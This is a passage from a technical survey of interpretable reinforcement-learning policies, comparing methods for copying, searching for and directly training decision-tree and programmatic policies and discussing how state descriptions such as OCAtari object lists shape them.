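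Where the solver finished, any shortfall comes from the limit on the tree's size, not from a failure of the method. No tree with eight leaves scores above 0.96 on the smallest Frozen Lake, so gaining the missing 0.04 would require a larger tree.

Vos and Verwer also ran dtControl, a tool that grows a tree until it reproduces a given policy exactly. On 3D navigation, where a robot crosses a grid and may disappear at any cell, dtControl's tree had 68 questions. OMDT's tree performed equally well with seven, because OMDT didn't have to reproduce a particular policy.

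Copying did better than the averages suggest. VIPER matched OMDT on three problems, came within 0.02 of it on the traffic-light problem, and scored slightly higher on one of the computer-network problems. VIPER failed badly on only a few problems, for different reasons.

### Why a copy of a perfect policy can fail

In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so an agent that tries to go up is equally likely to go up, left or right. On the 12x12 grid, VIPER scored 0.19 with a perfect teacher, while OMDT scored 0.68.

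Vos and Verwer plotted 10,000 runs of each policy. The teacher often passes through the right-hand part of the grid, and VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy what the teacher does there. But VIPER's tree rarely got that far, because it fell into holes on the left, where it had too few leaves to steer properly. OMDT used its leaves for the part of the grid that its own tree visits.

DAgger was supposed to prevent this by collecting the student's own states, and VIPER does the same. But the data still contain the teacher's runs from the first round, and each label is the best action for an agent that will go on acting like the teacher. Suppose a short path to the goal winds past several holes and a long path runs straight along a wall. The teacher takes the short path, so the state where the paths split is labeled with the turn onto the short path. A student with three leaves can't manage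 the bends and should take the long path, but the labels never direct it there. VIPER's weights don't help, because they are also calculated as if the teacher takes over after each mistake.

Andriushchenko and colleagues' example of a slippery maze is a mild case of this. The best tree of depth two steers away from a staircase-shaped corner because it has too few tests to handle the corner well.

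In theory, a student trained with DAgger does as well as its teacher in the limit, but only if it can represent the teacher's policy. A tree with thousands of nodes often can, which is why Bastani and colleagues' larger trees played so well, but a tree with eight leaves is often too small.

VIPER's low score on the exclusive-or problem has a different explanation. The states are points on a plane, and the agent earns 1 for the action that an exclusive-or rule prescribes and −1 for the other. The rule fits easily into a tree of depth three, and OMDT found a perfect tree in less than a minute. VIPER scored only 0.34, probably because it fits its trees with CART, which handles exclusive-or badly even in ordinary prediction. An exact method for classification trees might have copied the teacher perfectly. OMDT differs from VIPER both in what it optimises and in how thoroughly it searches, so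 Vos and Verwer's experiment does not separate the two effects. Running VIPER with an exact tree learner would show how much of the gap on the other problems comes from copying itself.

On tic-tac-toe, VIPER scored 0.80 in 21 seconds, while OMDT scored 0.43 after two hours. The best tree of depth three must be at least as good as VIPER's, so OMDT's solver had not found it in that time. The program for this game has 218,175 constraints and about 10^20 possible trees, and on problems this large the exact method's advantage is only theoretical.

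### What bounds promise about a copied policy

DAgger's bound is little help in predicting how much return a small tree might lose by copying a network, because the bound depends on the error rate of the best available student. If the best small tree disagrees with the teacher in 20% of states, T is 100 and u is 5, the bound allows an extra loss of 5 × 100 × 0.2 = 100, which is already the most that any run can lose.

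Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, adapt an older result to the case where the student comes from a simpler class than the teacher. For rewards between 0 and 1, it implies that

student's return − teacher's return ≥ A − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³).

A measures how the student's actions compare with the teacher's in the states the teacher visits, judged by the teacher's Q-values. It is 0 for a perfect copy and negative if the student chooses worse actions. D is the largest difference between the two policies in any single state, calculated by adding up how much their probabilities for each action differ.

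The second term is small only when the policies are nearly identical. Suppose γ is 0.9, so the return can't exceed 10. If the policies' action probabilities never differ by more than 0.05 in total, the term is about 1.1. But a decision tree picks a single action in each state. If its teacher does too, disagreeing in even one state makes D equal to 2 and the term 1,800. The bound is therefore uninformative for trees unless the copy is perfect.

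Dispoto and colleagues use the bound as a guide to training rather than as a guarantee. Their algorithm, EXPLAIN, fits a linear policy that gives each action a probability. It raises the first term and lowers the sum of squared differences between the policies, instead of the largest difference. Unlike DAgger, it needs only one batch of recorded runs, so it doesn't have to query the teacher again.

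They tested it on a pendulum task with 100 possible actions, designed so that different actions often have the same effect. Behaviour cloning alone produced a linear policy close to the teacher. Adding the first term raised the average score and made scores less variable, probably because the student no longer had to match the teacher's choice among equally good actions. On a version of MountainCar with 50 actions, cloning alone was enough.

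They also applied EXPLAIN to a trading agent built from boosted trees, which used many market features. The linear copy relied mainly on two, the volume of the best offers to buy and the volume of the best offers to sell. It bought when the first was larger and sold short when it was smaller. Its profits were satisfactory compared with the original's, but only in a simulation without transaction costs, so the rule shows what the agent had learned but not how to make money in a real market.

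EXPLAIN learns only from the teacher's runs, so it could fail on Frozen Lake as VIPER did. These bounds don't replace running the copy and comparing its return with the teacher's.

### The cost of a complete model

OMDT requires the probability and reward of every transition. Specifying all of these is realistic for a board game, a computer protocol or a small inventory, but not for a patient or a city street. VIPER needs only a teacher and a simulator.

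The number of constraints grows with the number of states times the number of actions and leaves, and the solver's time can grow exponentially with the size of the program. A problem with 16 states took two seconds, while one with 101 states and 100 actions per state took 42 minutes. The solver didn't finish the largest problem, which had 2,424 states. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that finding the best tree policy of a fixed shape is NP-hard, as it is for classification trees.

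Two later methods are faster on many problems. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, replace the single large program with a series of smaller ones:

1. Start with any policy and calculate the value of each state under it.
2. Score every action in every state by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it leads to.
3. Find the tree whose actions have the highest total score.
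4. Calculate the values under this tree and repeat.

The values stay fixed during the search for a tree, so a state's score depends only on the action the tree chooses there, and several processors can share the work. The search can find the best tree for each round, but the rounds are certain to lead to the best policy only if a small tree can represent an optimal policy of the whole MDP. Small trees can't do this on Frozen Lake and similar problems.

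Xiong and colleagues tested SPOT against OMDT on nine problems with up to 7,958 states, with an hour for each. SPOT scored higher on five and lower on four, mostly by small margins. Starting SPOT from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes helped on some of the larger problems. On a model of the FireWire protocol, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.64. The researchers also report a 506% improvement on a network protocol, but the score rose only from 0.0005 to 0.003, still almost no better than random. On the tiger problem, starting from OMDT's tree made SPOT's score worse than OMDT's (0.65 against 0.81).

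Andriushchenko and colleagues' program, dtPaynt, takes another approach to the full problem:

1. Take a set of trees, at first all those of the permitted depth. For each state, list the actions that at least one tree in the set would take.
2. Find the best policy that may choose freely from these lists, whether or not it fits into a tree. This is an ordinary MDP, so it is quick to solve, and no tree in the set can do better.
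3. If this policy is no better than the best tree so far, discard the whole set.
4. Otherwise, ask a logic solver whether the policy fits into one of the trees. If so, record that tree as the best so far and discard the rest of the set.
5. If it doesn't fit, split the set in two and repeat.

The researchers compared the two programs on 21 problems at tree depths one to eight, with 20 minutes for each run. On the ten smaller problems, the results were similar, with OMDT finding slightly better trees on two. On the 11 larger ones, which had up to 10,000 states, OMDT never did better. On several of these, it hardly improved on a policy without any questions, while dtPaynt came within 1% of the optimum. In most runs neither program finished, so the trees were good but not proven optimal.

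Above that size, dtPaynt works only if a very small tree is enough. For a version of the game Pac-Man with 853,000 states, it found a tree with six questions that scored 0.76. dtControl's exact copy of an optimal policy scored 1 but used 144 questions.

Combining copying with search helps when no very small tree is good enough. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt alone failed, and dtControl produced a tree with 236 questions. dtPaynt then replaced parts of that tree with smaller ones, as long as the return stayed within 1% of the optimum. After half an hour, the tree had 22 questions. On another protocol, an hour of the same method only reduced the tree from 841 questions to 452, which is still far too many to read.

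### Searching with only a simulator

A guarantee doesn't always require a complete model. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) shows how to find the best small tree for a system that can be run but not inspected. The program also needs no teacher. It runs every tree up to a given size in the simulator, starting with the smallest, and keeps the best.

This would take far too long without a way to skip trees. Suppose a tree tests whether a pendulum's angle is at least 1, and every angle that passed during the run was 2.3 or more. Raising the threshold to 2 would send every state the same way, so the run would be identical, and the program can go straight to a threshold of 3. To do this, it tracks the smallest passing value for every test in the tree, which takes almost no extra computation. It also stops a run as soon as the tree being tried can no longer beat the best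 one so far.

For trees of depth two on cart-pole, skipping reduced the number of runs from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the time from three seconds to a fifth of a second. On the pendulum, it reduced the number of runs from 845,000 to 126,000. Demirović and colleagues also looked for a single tree that works from 100 different starting positions. On the pendulum, this took 24 seconds, only about eight times as long as for one position, because a tree that fails from one position doesn't need to be tested from the others.

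The tree is guaranteed to be the best only among trees that use a fixed list of thresholds, and only for the starting positions in the test, so it may fail from other positions. The solving time grows exponentially with the size of the tree and the number of thresholds. Finding a depth-three tree for MountainCar took six seconds with five thresholds per variable and more than seven minutes with 20. The test problems have only a few state variables, and the researchers expect the method to be impractical for large trees or for systems with many variables.

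More thresholds can occasionally save time. On cart-pole, the search took 24 minutes on average with ten thresholds per variable and ten seconds with 15. The 15 thresholds happened to allow a tree that balanced the pole for the maximum of 10,000 steps, so the search could stop once it found that tree.

The method also requires a deterministic system, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. If the ice were slippery, one run of a tree would no longer show how good the tree is, and skipping a threshold would no longer be safe. None of these searches can guarantee the best small tree for a system that behaves randomly and exists only as a simulator. Copying a network still works there, but the student may waste its few leaves on states it will never reach.

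## Training a decision tree policy directly by trial and error

A neural network can learn a policy from only a simulator and a reward. If a small tree could learn the same way, it would use its few leaves for the states it reaches, and it would need neither a teacher nor a complete model of the environment. But the learning algorithm would have to choose the test at each branch as well as the action at each leaf.

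### Turning questions into actions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) lets the agent learn these choices by adding questions, such as "is x at most 1?", to its list of actions. The agent may ask questions before each move, and the environment records what the answers have revealed so far as a lower and an upper bound on every feature.

1. At the start, the bounds are as wide as possible, because the agent knows nothing.
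2. A question narrows one of the bounds and leaves the underlying state unchanged. The agent receives a fixed reward ζ for it, normally a small penalty.
3. A move earns the usual reward and changes the state. It also resets the bounds, so the agent has to start asking again.

If the agent chooses its actions based only on the bounds, its policy is a decision tree. The widest bounds correspond to the top of the tree, each question to a branching point, and each move to a leaf. To write out the tree, a program looks up what the agent does when given the widest bounds, follows both answers to any question it asks, and repeats this for each new set of bounds until every path ends in a move. The agent can be a neural network during training, because the finished tree reproduces its behaviour exactly.

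The penalty for asking a question controls the size of the tree, because a question is worth asking only if it leads to moves whose extra reward exceeds the penalty. Topin and colleagues also discount rewards much less after a question than after a move, so that asking doesn't make future rewards count for much less.

One of their tests shows why direct training could be better than copying. A car travels 50 units along a road with three lanes. The first lane has no potholes but earns 10% less per unit, and hitting a pothole in either of the other two loses 5 points. A shallow tree can't store the positions of all the potholes, so it should stay in the first lane and earn about 45 points. With a tight limit on depth, the directly trained trees did this. Trees from VIPER, the copying method described earlier, imitated an expert that switches lanes to avoid potholes, and scored much worse.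 Without a depth limit, the best directly trained version averaged 49.2 points and VIPER averaged 46.3.

### Acting without seeing the state

The agent must not see the full state, or it would have no reason to ask questions about it. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) point out in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* that hiding part of the state makes the task a partially observable MDP. The best policy for such a problem generally depends on everything the agent has observed so far. But a decision tree starts again from the top before every move, so the agent has no memory of earlier moves.

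Policies without memory can be much worse than policies with memory. In an example from Kaelbling (1996), an agent looking for a printer takes infinitely many steps on average under any deterministic memoryless policy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the best memoryless policy may also have to choose actions at random, which an ordinary decision tree doesn't do. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, even with a complete model of the environment.

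Learning is also harder when the agent has no memory and observes only part of the state, because the policy that is best on average may be a poor choice from some states. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every state, so an algorithm can improve its estimate for each state separately.

These results describe the worst case. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, often performs poorly on these problems, but a version of the related algorithm Sarsa often performs very well. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the difficulty matters for small trees.

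### Four cells and one question

Kohler and colleagues built a problem small enough that they could calculate the right answer. It is a two-by-two grid with the goal in the bottom-right cell. Each cell's x and y coordinates are either 0.5 or 1.5. Every action at the goal earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent there, and all other actions earn nothing.

The best tree has one test, whether x is at most 1. If it is, the agent moves right; otherwise, it moves down. An agent that starts at the top left moves right, checks x again, and moves down to the goal. The agent can choose from four moves and two possible tests for each of nine possible sets of bounds, so there are 6^9, or about ten million, deterministic policies, many of which amount to the same tree.

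In this experiment, ζ is a bonus instead of a penalty. Kohler and colleagues discount questions as heavily as moves, with γ = 0.99, and an agent that asks before every move at the goal collects its reward only half as often. Without a bonus, always moving right would score slightly higher than the one-question tree, even though it never reaches the goal from the top row. With a bonus of 0.5, their formulas give these average returns:

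| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Always move right | 49.8 |
| Ask questions forever | 50.0 |
| One-question tree | 73.9 |
| Toss a coin between right and down | 98.5 |

The coin-toss policy does best because it always reaches the goal eventually and no time goes to questions. Among deterministic policies, the one-question tree is best on average but not from every cell. From the top right, always moving down is worth 99, while the tree is worth only 74.

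This probably explains how learning goes wrong. An agent that hasn't asked anything can't tell whether it is already at the goal. Once it reaches the goal by chance, every move earns a reward of 1 immediately, so moving without asking looks better than asking about x. If the algorithm learns to move without asking, its final policy fails from half of the starting cells.

Kohler and colleagues first trained several algorithms with 100 different bonuses between 0 and 1, and repeated each run 100 times. The most common result was a tree with no questions, which always makes the same move. With a bonus of 0.5, Q-learning produced such a tree almost every time.

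They then fixed the bonus at 0.5 and tried a wide range of settings, running each ten times for a million steps. Q-learning found the best tree in 3% of runs. On the plain grid, where it could see its position, it found the best policy in about 50% of runs. It did equally well when it could both see its position and ask questions, so the extra actions weren't the cause of the failures.

Asymmetric algorithms, which use the full state during training but not afterwards, improved the results somewhat. Such an algorithm keeps one table of values for full states and another for bounds. The table for bounds chooses the actions and becomes the tree, while the table for full states supplies the estimates of future reward used to train both tables. Topin and colleagues had used the same idea.

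Asymmetric Q-learning found the one-question tree in all ten runs with the best of 768 settings. So the problem is solvable, but choosing the best setting afterwards makes the method look more reliable than it is. A setting that works half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so among hundreds of such settings, one might do it by luck.

Kohler and colleagues also repeated Topin and colleagues' cart-pole experiment, in which trees could make at most two checks before each push. The original paper reported averages of 199 out of 200 for the two versions of the method that used neural networks. In the repetition, the best configurations of those versions averaged only 139 and 53. A few runs produced good trees, scoring up to 175, but the most common trees pushed in one direction forever or repeated the same check forever. Copying a network gave much more consistent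 results, with a typical tree scoring 185. The original paper didn't explain how it enforced the depth limit, so some of the discrepancy may come from details that Kohler and colleagues had to guess.

### Why classification is the easy case

To check that partial observability was the cause, Kohler and colleagues turned a classification task into the same kind of problem. Each state is a case from the training data, each move assigns a label, and a correct label earns a reward of 1. The next case is drawn at random, whatever label the agent chose. The task had four cases and two labels, and one question was enough to separate the labels. Across 200 values of ζ, ordinary Q-learning, Sarsa and a policy-gradient method consistently found the best tree.

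The difference is in what the agent learns from an answer. Suppose 100 patients in the clinic's data have missed an appointment before, and 60 of them will miss the next one. Once the agent knows a patient is in this group, predicting a miss is right 60% of the time, regardless of the rest of the tree. The bounds contain everything the agent needs to judge its options, so the task is an ordinary MDP. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this special case to train classification trees.

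In the grid, the value of moving down before checking anything depends on how often the agent is already at the goal, which depends on its policy. Changing one part of the tree therefore changes the data used to judge every other part. The algorithm is estimating values that change as it learns, and it can settle on a bad tree that looks good on the data that tree produces.

The classification task is also easier because its rewards aren't delayed. But delay can't fully explain the difference, because Q-learning solved the grid with a visible position about half the time, even though that grid has the same delays.

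### Trees of a fixed shape

Another approach fixes the shape of the tree in advance and trains its contents. The policy takes the whole state as input, and following a path from top to bottom takes no time in the environment, so questions don't use up moves. Training relies on policy gradients, which adjust a policy's numbers to make rewarding actions more likely. Ordinary yes-or-no questions have no useful gradient, so researchers have to modify them or work around the problem.

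In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) made the tree's questions soft. Each question takes a weighted sum of all the features and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. If the number is 0.7, the policy averages the action probabilities from the two branches, giving one branch a weight of 70% and the other 30%. The tree's output then changes smoothly with its weights. The researchers also analysed a small example in which Q-learning's updates to a threshold could settle at five points, only one of them correct, while policy gradients could settle at just one point, close to the correct value.

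A soft tree is hard to read, so Silva and colleagues converted it after training. They kept only the feature with the largest weight at each question and the most likely action at each leaf. This conversion can change the tree's answers. For example, a question might test whether 0.6x + 0.5y exceeds 0.5. For x = 0.5 and y = 0.9, the sum is 0.75, so the answer is yes. After conversion, the question is whether x exceeds 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83, and the answer is no.

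On cart-pole, the conversion lowered the score only from 500 to 499.5. On Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land between two flags, the score fell from 97.9 to −88. A later paper, *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026), adds a penalty during training that pushes each question towards a few features, which should make it easier to read.

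SYMPOL avoids the conversion by training an ordinary tree from the start. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, give every question a score and a threshold for each feature. The question uses only the feature with the highest score. To answer it, the program applies the logistic function to the feature minus its threshold and rounds the result to 0 or 1. For a value of 1.2 and a threshold of 1, the function gives 0.55, which rounds to 1.

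Rounding has no useful gradient either, so to work out how to adjust the tree, the program uses the slope of the smooth curve at 0.55, as if it had never rounded. This method, called a straight-through estimator, gives an inexact direction of improvement, but the policy that collects the rewards is always the readable tree.

A small change near the top of a tree can send many states to different leaves, which makes training unstable. Marton and colleagues therefore gradually increase the amount of experience they collect between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount, and increase the batch size at the same rate. They also use a neural network to estimate the values of states during training. This network doesn't need to be interpretable because the finished policy doesn't use it.

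The table compares SYMPOL with converted soft trees and with trees copied from a network. Scores are averages over five training runs, each tested five times, and higher is better. Size is the total number of questions and leaves.

| Task | SYMPOL | Converted soft tree | Copy, depth 5 | Copy, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 128 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −205 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
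| Lunar Lander | −57 | −221 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| MountainCar | 94 | −10 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,343 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |
| Average size | 50.5 | 16.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 | – |

SYMPOL's advantage over copying is large on Lunar Lander and the pendulum but small or absent on the other tasks. On the three tasks where VIPER could run, its results were close to those of the simpler copying method. SYMPOL still scored about 300 points less than the network on Lunar Lander. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because no tree of that size can land well or because training failed to find one that can.

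SYMPOL did better on some tasks with discrete features. In one grid world with a gap in a wall of lava, it scored 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the network and 0.799 for the best tree copied from it. A tree copied from a poor network is unlikely to do much better than the network, so direct training has a clear advantage when the network is unreliable.

The trees were also useful to read. In another grid world, SYMPOL's agent reached the goal every time, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as expected from the tree. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree checked where the goal was.

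### What SYMPOL needs from its user

Marton and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each task, with 60 trials per method. SYMPOL had 15 settings to tune, only one more than the network, including six learning rates for different parts of the model. A run of a million steps took about 30 seconds on four of the control tasks and nearly seven minutes on Lunar Lander. Sixty such runs are feasible in a fast simulator but would be impractical on a real robot.

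Performance depends heavily on the stabilising techniques. Without the growing batches, the MountainCar score fell from 94 to −1,819. Using a tree instead of a network to estimate values lowered the cart-pole score from 500 to 136.

The comparison with copying may favour SYMPOL a little. The researchers tuned SYMPOL for its tree's score, but tuned the networks for the networks' own scores. They then copied the best network, though a slightly worse one might have been easier to copy.

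The user also has to choose the depth. All the SYMPOL trees started with seven levels, or 127 questions, and became much smaller when a program removed the branches that no state could reach. SYMPOL has no equivalent of ζ, so someone who wants a smaller tree has to lower the depth and train again. Vos and Verwer, who developed the exact method OMDT, take a more flexible approach in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They start with a single leaf and use the agent's latest experience to refine the tree repeatedly, with the greedy methods that build ordinary regression trees.

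### How far the grid supports the researchers' advice

Kohler and colleagues advise others to focus on copying or on trees of a fixed shape, and say that trying to overcome partial observability "seems like a bad research direction". A method that usually fails to find a one-question tree for a four-cell grid is unlikely to be reliable on harder problems. The comparison with runs where the position is visible is also convincing evidence that partial observability causes the failures.

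But the grid is unusually unfavourable in one respect, because questions delay the reward at the goal and so give the agent an incentive to stop asking once it gets there. Topin and colleagues intended questions not to reduce the value of later rewards. If that were the case, the one-question tree would be worth about 99 even without a bonus, and always moving right would still be worth 49.8. The best tree would then have a clearer advantage, and Q-learning might find it more often. However, the method also did badly in the cart-pole repetition, which used no discounting, and this suggests that discounting isn't the whole problem.

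A low success rate also matters less if each run takes little compute. Anyone with a simulator can train many trees, measure their returns and keep the best. With a 3% chance of success per run, 100 runs would find the best tree about 95% of the time. On cart-pole, though, even the best of 20 directly trained trees scored lower than a typical copied tree.

Copying can also fail on the same grid. Once the agent is at the goal, all four moves are equally good. Kohler and colleagues trained a teacher that always broke ties by taking the first action on its list, and it usually moved left at the goal. The teacher then used three moves, which a tree with two leaves cannot reproduce, and the copies were often poor. When the teacher broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the best tree. This failure is easy to fix, unlike the ones on Frozen Lake, where the teacher's route was too complicated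 for a small tree.

The advice to use trees of a fixed shape has less direct support, because Kohler and colleagues didn't test any on the grid. Fixing the shape also removes only part of the difficulty, since the best action at one leaf still depends on the actions at the others. SYMPOL still beats copying on some tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that its tree is the best, or even close.

For now, it makes sense to try copying first when a good network is available, and direct training is worth trying if the copy does much worse than the network. SYMPOL's published scores come from trees with about 25 questions on average, so they don't show how well it would do with seven questions. Copying failed on Frozen Lake at that size, which is also where a better method would be most useful.

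## How the description of the state limits interpretable policies

Copying, exact search and direct training all have to build a tree from the features they receive. A small tree can only be good if some of those features, or simple combinations of them, indicate what to do. Whether they do depends heavily on the description of the state, as the video game Pong shows.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Neural networks usually receive the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, which makes 28,224 brightness values. A tree could test whether one of these pixels is bright, but that would only show whether something is at that spot. Finding the ball would take a great many such tests, and so would finding the paddle. If the state contains the heights of the ball and the paddle instead, a sensible policy can be as short as "move the paddle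 towards the ball's height".

Even then, an ordinary tree can't directly test whether the ball is above the paddle, because it compares one feature at a time with a fixed threshold. It has to locate the band of the screen the ball is in, then test whether the paddle is above or below that band. The playing area is about 156 pixels high. With bands of 16 pixels, the height of the paddle, this takes a tree of 19 tests, and with bands of four pixels it takes 77. With the vertical distance between ball and paddle as an added feature, one test is enough to choose between up and down.

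### Turning the screen into a list of objects

Much of the research on readable policies for Atari games relies on OCAtari, a program that replaces the screen with a list of objects and their positions. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of producing the list, one of which searches the screen for each object's colour. In Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the scores, so the researchers added a rule about where each can appear.

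The other method reads the positions from the game's 128 bytes of memory and is about 50 times faster. To find out what the bytes meant, the researchers had people and programs play the games, tracked the objects by colour, and looked for bytes that changed with the objects' positions. They could also alter a byte and watch what happened on the screen. Some games pack several facts into one byte, such as an object's type and its orientation, and the researchers had to separate these by hand.

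When the paper appeared, the colour method covered 46 games and the memory method 44. Each game had needed its own rules, and a robot's camera has no game memory to read. Neural networks can learn to discover objects, but they were much less reliable. On seven games, two such networks had average detection scores of 31% and 77%, against 94% for the memory method. (The score combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct.)

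The object lists seem to keep most of what a player needs. In eight games, networks trained on positions did at least as well as networks trained on pixels. But the lists leave out the background, which is harmless in Pong, where the walls never change. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maze walls determine where the player can go.

### Adding relations between objects

Researchers used relations to describe states long before OCAtari. In Blocks World, a program has to stack blocks into a target arrangement. The state is a list of statements such as on(block1, block2), on(block2, table) and free(block1), which means that nothing is on top of block 1. A relational tree can test for any block that fits a description. For example, it might check whether anything is on top of the next block needed and, if so, move the topmost block to the table. The same test works for five blocks or fifty, whereas a tree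 that tests coordinates would need new branches for every block. The designer chooses the kinds of statement, and the simulator provides the ones that are true. Rudin and colleagues point out that for raw data, someone must also supply a way to extract the relations.

Concept-bottleneck agents apply the same idea to Atari games. They may choose actions only on the basis of concepts that people can understand. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build them in four steps:

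1. An extractor, here OCAtari, lists the objects in each frame with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. Functions written by people calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these concepts by reinforcement learning.
4. VIPER copies the network into a decision tree.

Trees depend on relations far more than networks do. When the researchers removed relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, but the networks' scores changed noticeably in only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, while a tree needs a long series of tests, as in the Pong example.

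An expert can also delete concepts that seem irrelevant, such as colour in Pong. This saves computation and makes the tree easier to read. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine among many other objects, pruning the concepts cut training time from 25 hours to nine. The table compares the agents' average scores with those of a network that sees pixels. In the guided version, an expert selected the concepts and, in some games, added extra rewards.

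| Game | Pixel network | All concepts | Guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
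| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The pixel networks are a weak standard, so the concept agents may look more competitive than they are. With an older version of the games and different training settings, the researchers' own pixel networks scored 10,433 on Asterix and 13,297 on Kangaroo, far more than any concept agent in the table. The trees may also be too large to read as a whole, since Delfosse and colleagues mention shallower trees as a possible next step.

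Reading the tree for Pong still showed that the agent was steering by the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation above 99%, and the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle is the more reliable guide. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both the concept agents and the pixel networks played no better than chance. Saliency maps had not revealed this dependence, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, it learned to play both versions of the game. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, someone had to see the pattern and know that it was misleading.

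Experts' corrections don't always work the first time. In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags, but the reward comes only at the end. The researchers added a reward based on the distance to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them, so they also had to add a reward for speed. An expert could design such rewards for a black box too, so not all of this work is due to interpretability, but named concepts make the rewards easier to write.

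These agents still depend on OCAtari for their objects. To imitate a less reliable extractor, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects and randomly shifted the positions by a few pixels. In every game except Kangaroo, networks that used the concepts still learned about as well as they did without these errors. Trees might be more sensitive, because a shift of one pixel can send a state down a different branch, but the researchers didn't report the same test for them. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaces OCAtari with an extractor that learns without labelled objects, so no step from pixels to rules needs access to the game's memory.

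### Policies as short programs

A program can calculate new quantities as it runs, so it doesn't need every useful combination supplied as a feature. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for short programs that drive a simulated racing car. This is the system whose loss of performance Rudin and colleagues could not explain in 2021.

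An expert writes a small programming language and a sketch, which is a template that restricts the program's form. The sketch for the car allows if-then conditions that switch between PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering. A PID controller keeps a quantity near a target by reacting to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the error's rate of change. The search then fills in the conditions and numbers so that the program imitates a trained neural network. As in DAgger, the search also collects the network's actions for situations that the program gets into but the network does not.

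One of the resulting programs controls acceleration with two of the 29 available sensors, the car's position on the track and its engine speed. If the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, the target engine speed is 0.44, and otherwise it is 0.40. The acceleration is

3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed).

Suppose the engine speed has been steady at 0.42. In the middle of the track, the program gives 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.08, so the car speeds up. Anywhere else the result is −0.08, so the car slows down. An engineer could check this rule in a few minutes.

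On the easier of two tracks, the program took 61.6 seconds per lap and the network took 54.3. On the harder one, the program took 159 seconds, 45% longer than the network's 110. A search without the network did much worse. The program it found took 127 seconds per lap on the easier track, and it found none that could finish a lap of the harder one. Copying the network was therefore not obviously the reason the program was slower than the network. These results don't rule out a faster short program.

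When the researchers searched the whole language without the expert's sketch, they found no program within 12 hours that could complete a lap on either track. So the expert has to know in advance that PID control suits the problem, which is reasonable to expect for cars but might not be for a new task.

The programs finished all four unfamiliar tracks that the researchers tried, while the networks crashed on every one. However, the programs drove more slowly and steered much more smoothly, so their success may come partly from caution rather than from being programs. A network trained to drive as cautiously might have finished too.

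### Forty thousand copied policies

In their 2025 evaluation, Kohler and colleagues looked for a general relationship between a task and the readable policies people can find for it. They used 16 environments: eight classic control tasks such as cart-pole, four simulated robots and four Atari games described by OCAtari. In each, they copied a trained network into linear policies, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small neural networks of various sizes. Repeated runs produced about 40,000 policies.

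They rewrote each policy as plain Python code with every operation written out, which they call unfolding. They then measured interpretability by the time the code takes to choose an action and by its size in bytes. Unfolding was necessary because the original versions called general-purpose library functions and took nearly the same time and space regardless of how many parameters they had.

By the first measure, ordinary trees were easier to follow than neural networks. But neither measure depends on whether the features mean anything to people. For example, a test on the ball's height and a test on an arbitrary pixel take the same time and space.

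Fairly small policies solved Pong, which has 20 state features, and the robot HalfCheetah, which has 17. Solving Pong meant winning by 14 points on average, which the largest policies did not do. No policy solved Seaquest, which has 180 features. No type of model was best on every task. A tree offered the best balance between size and score on Pong, and a small neural network offered the best balance on Lunar Lander.

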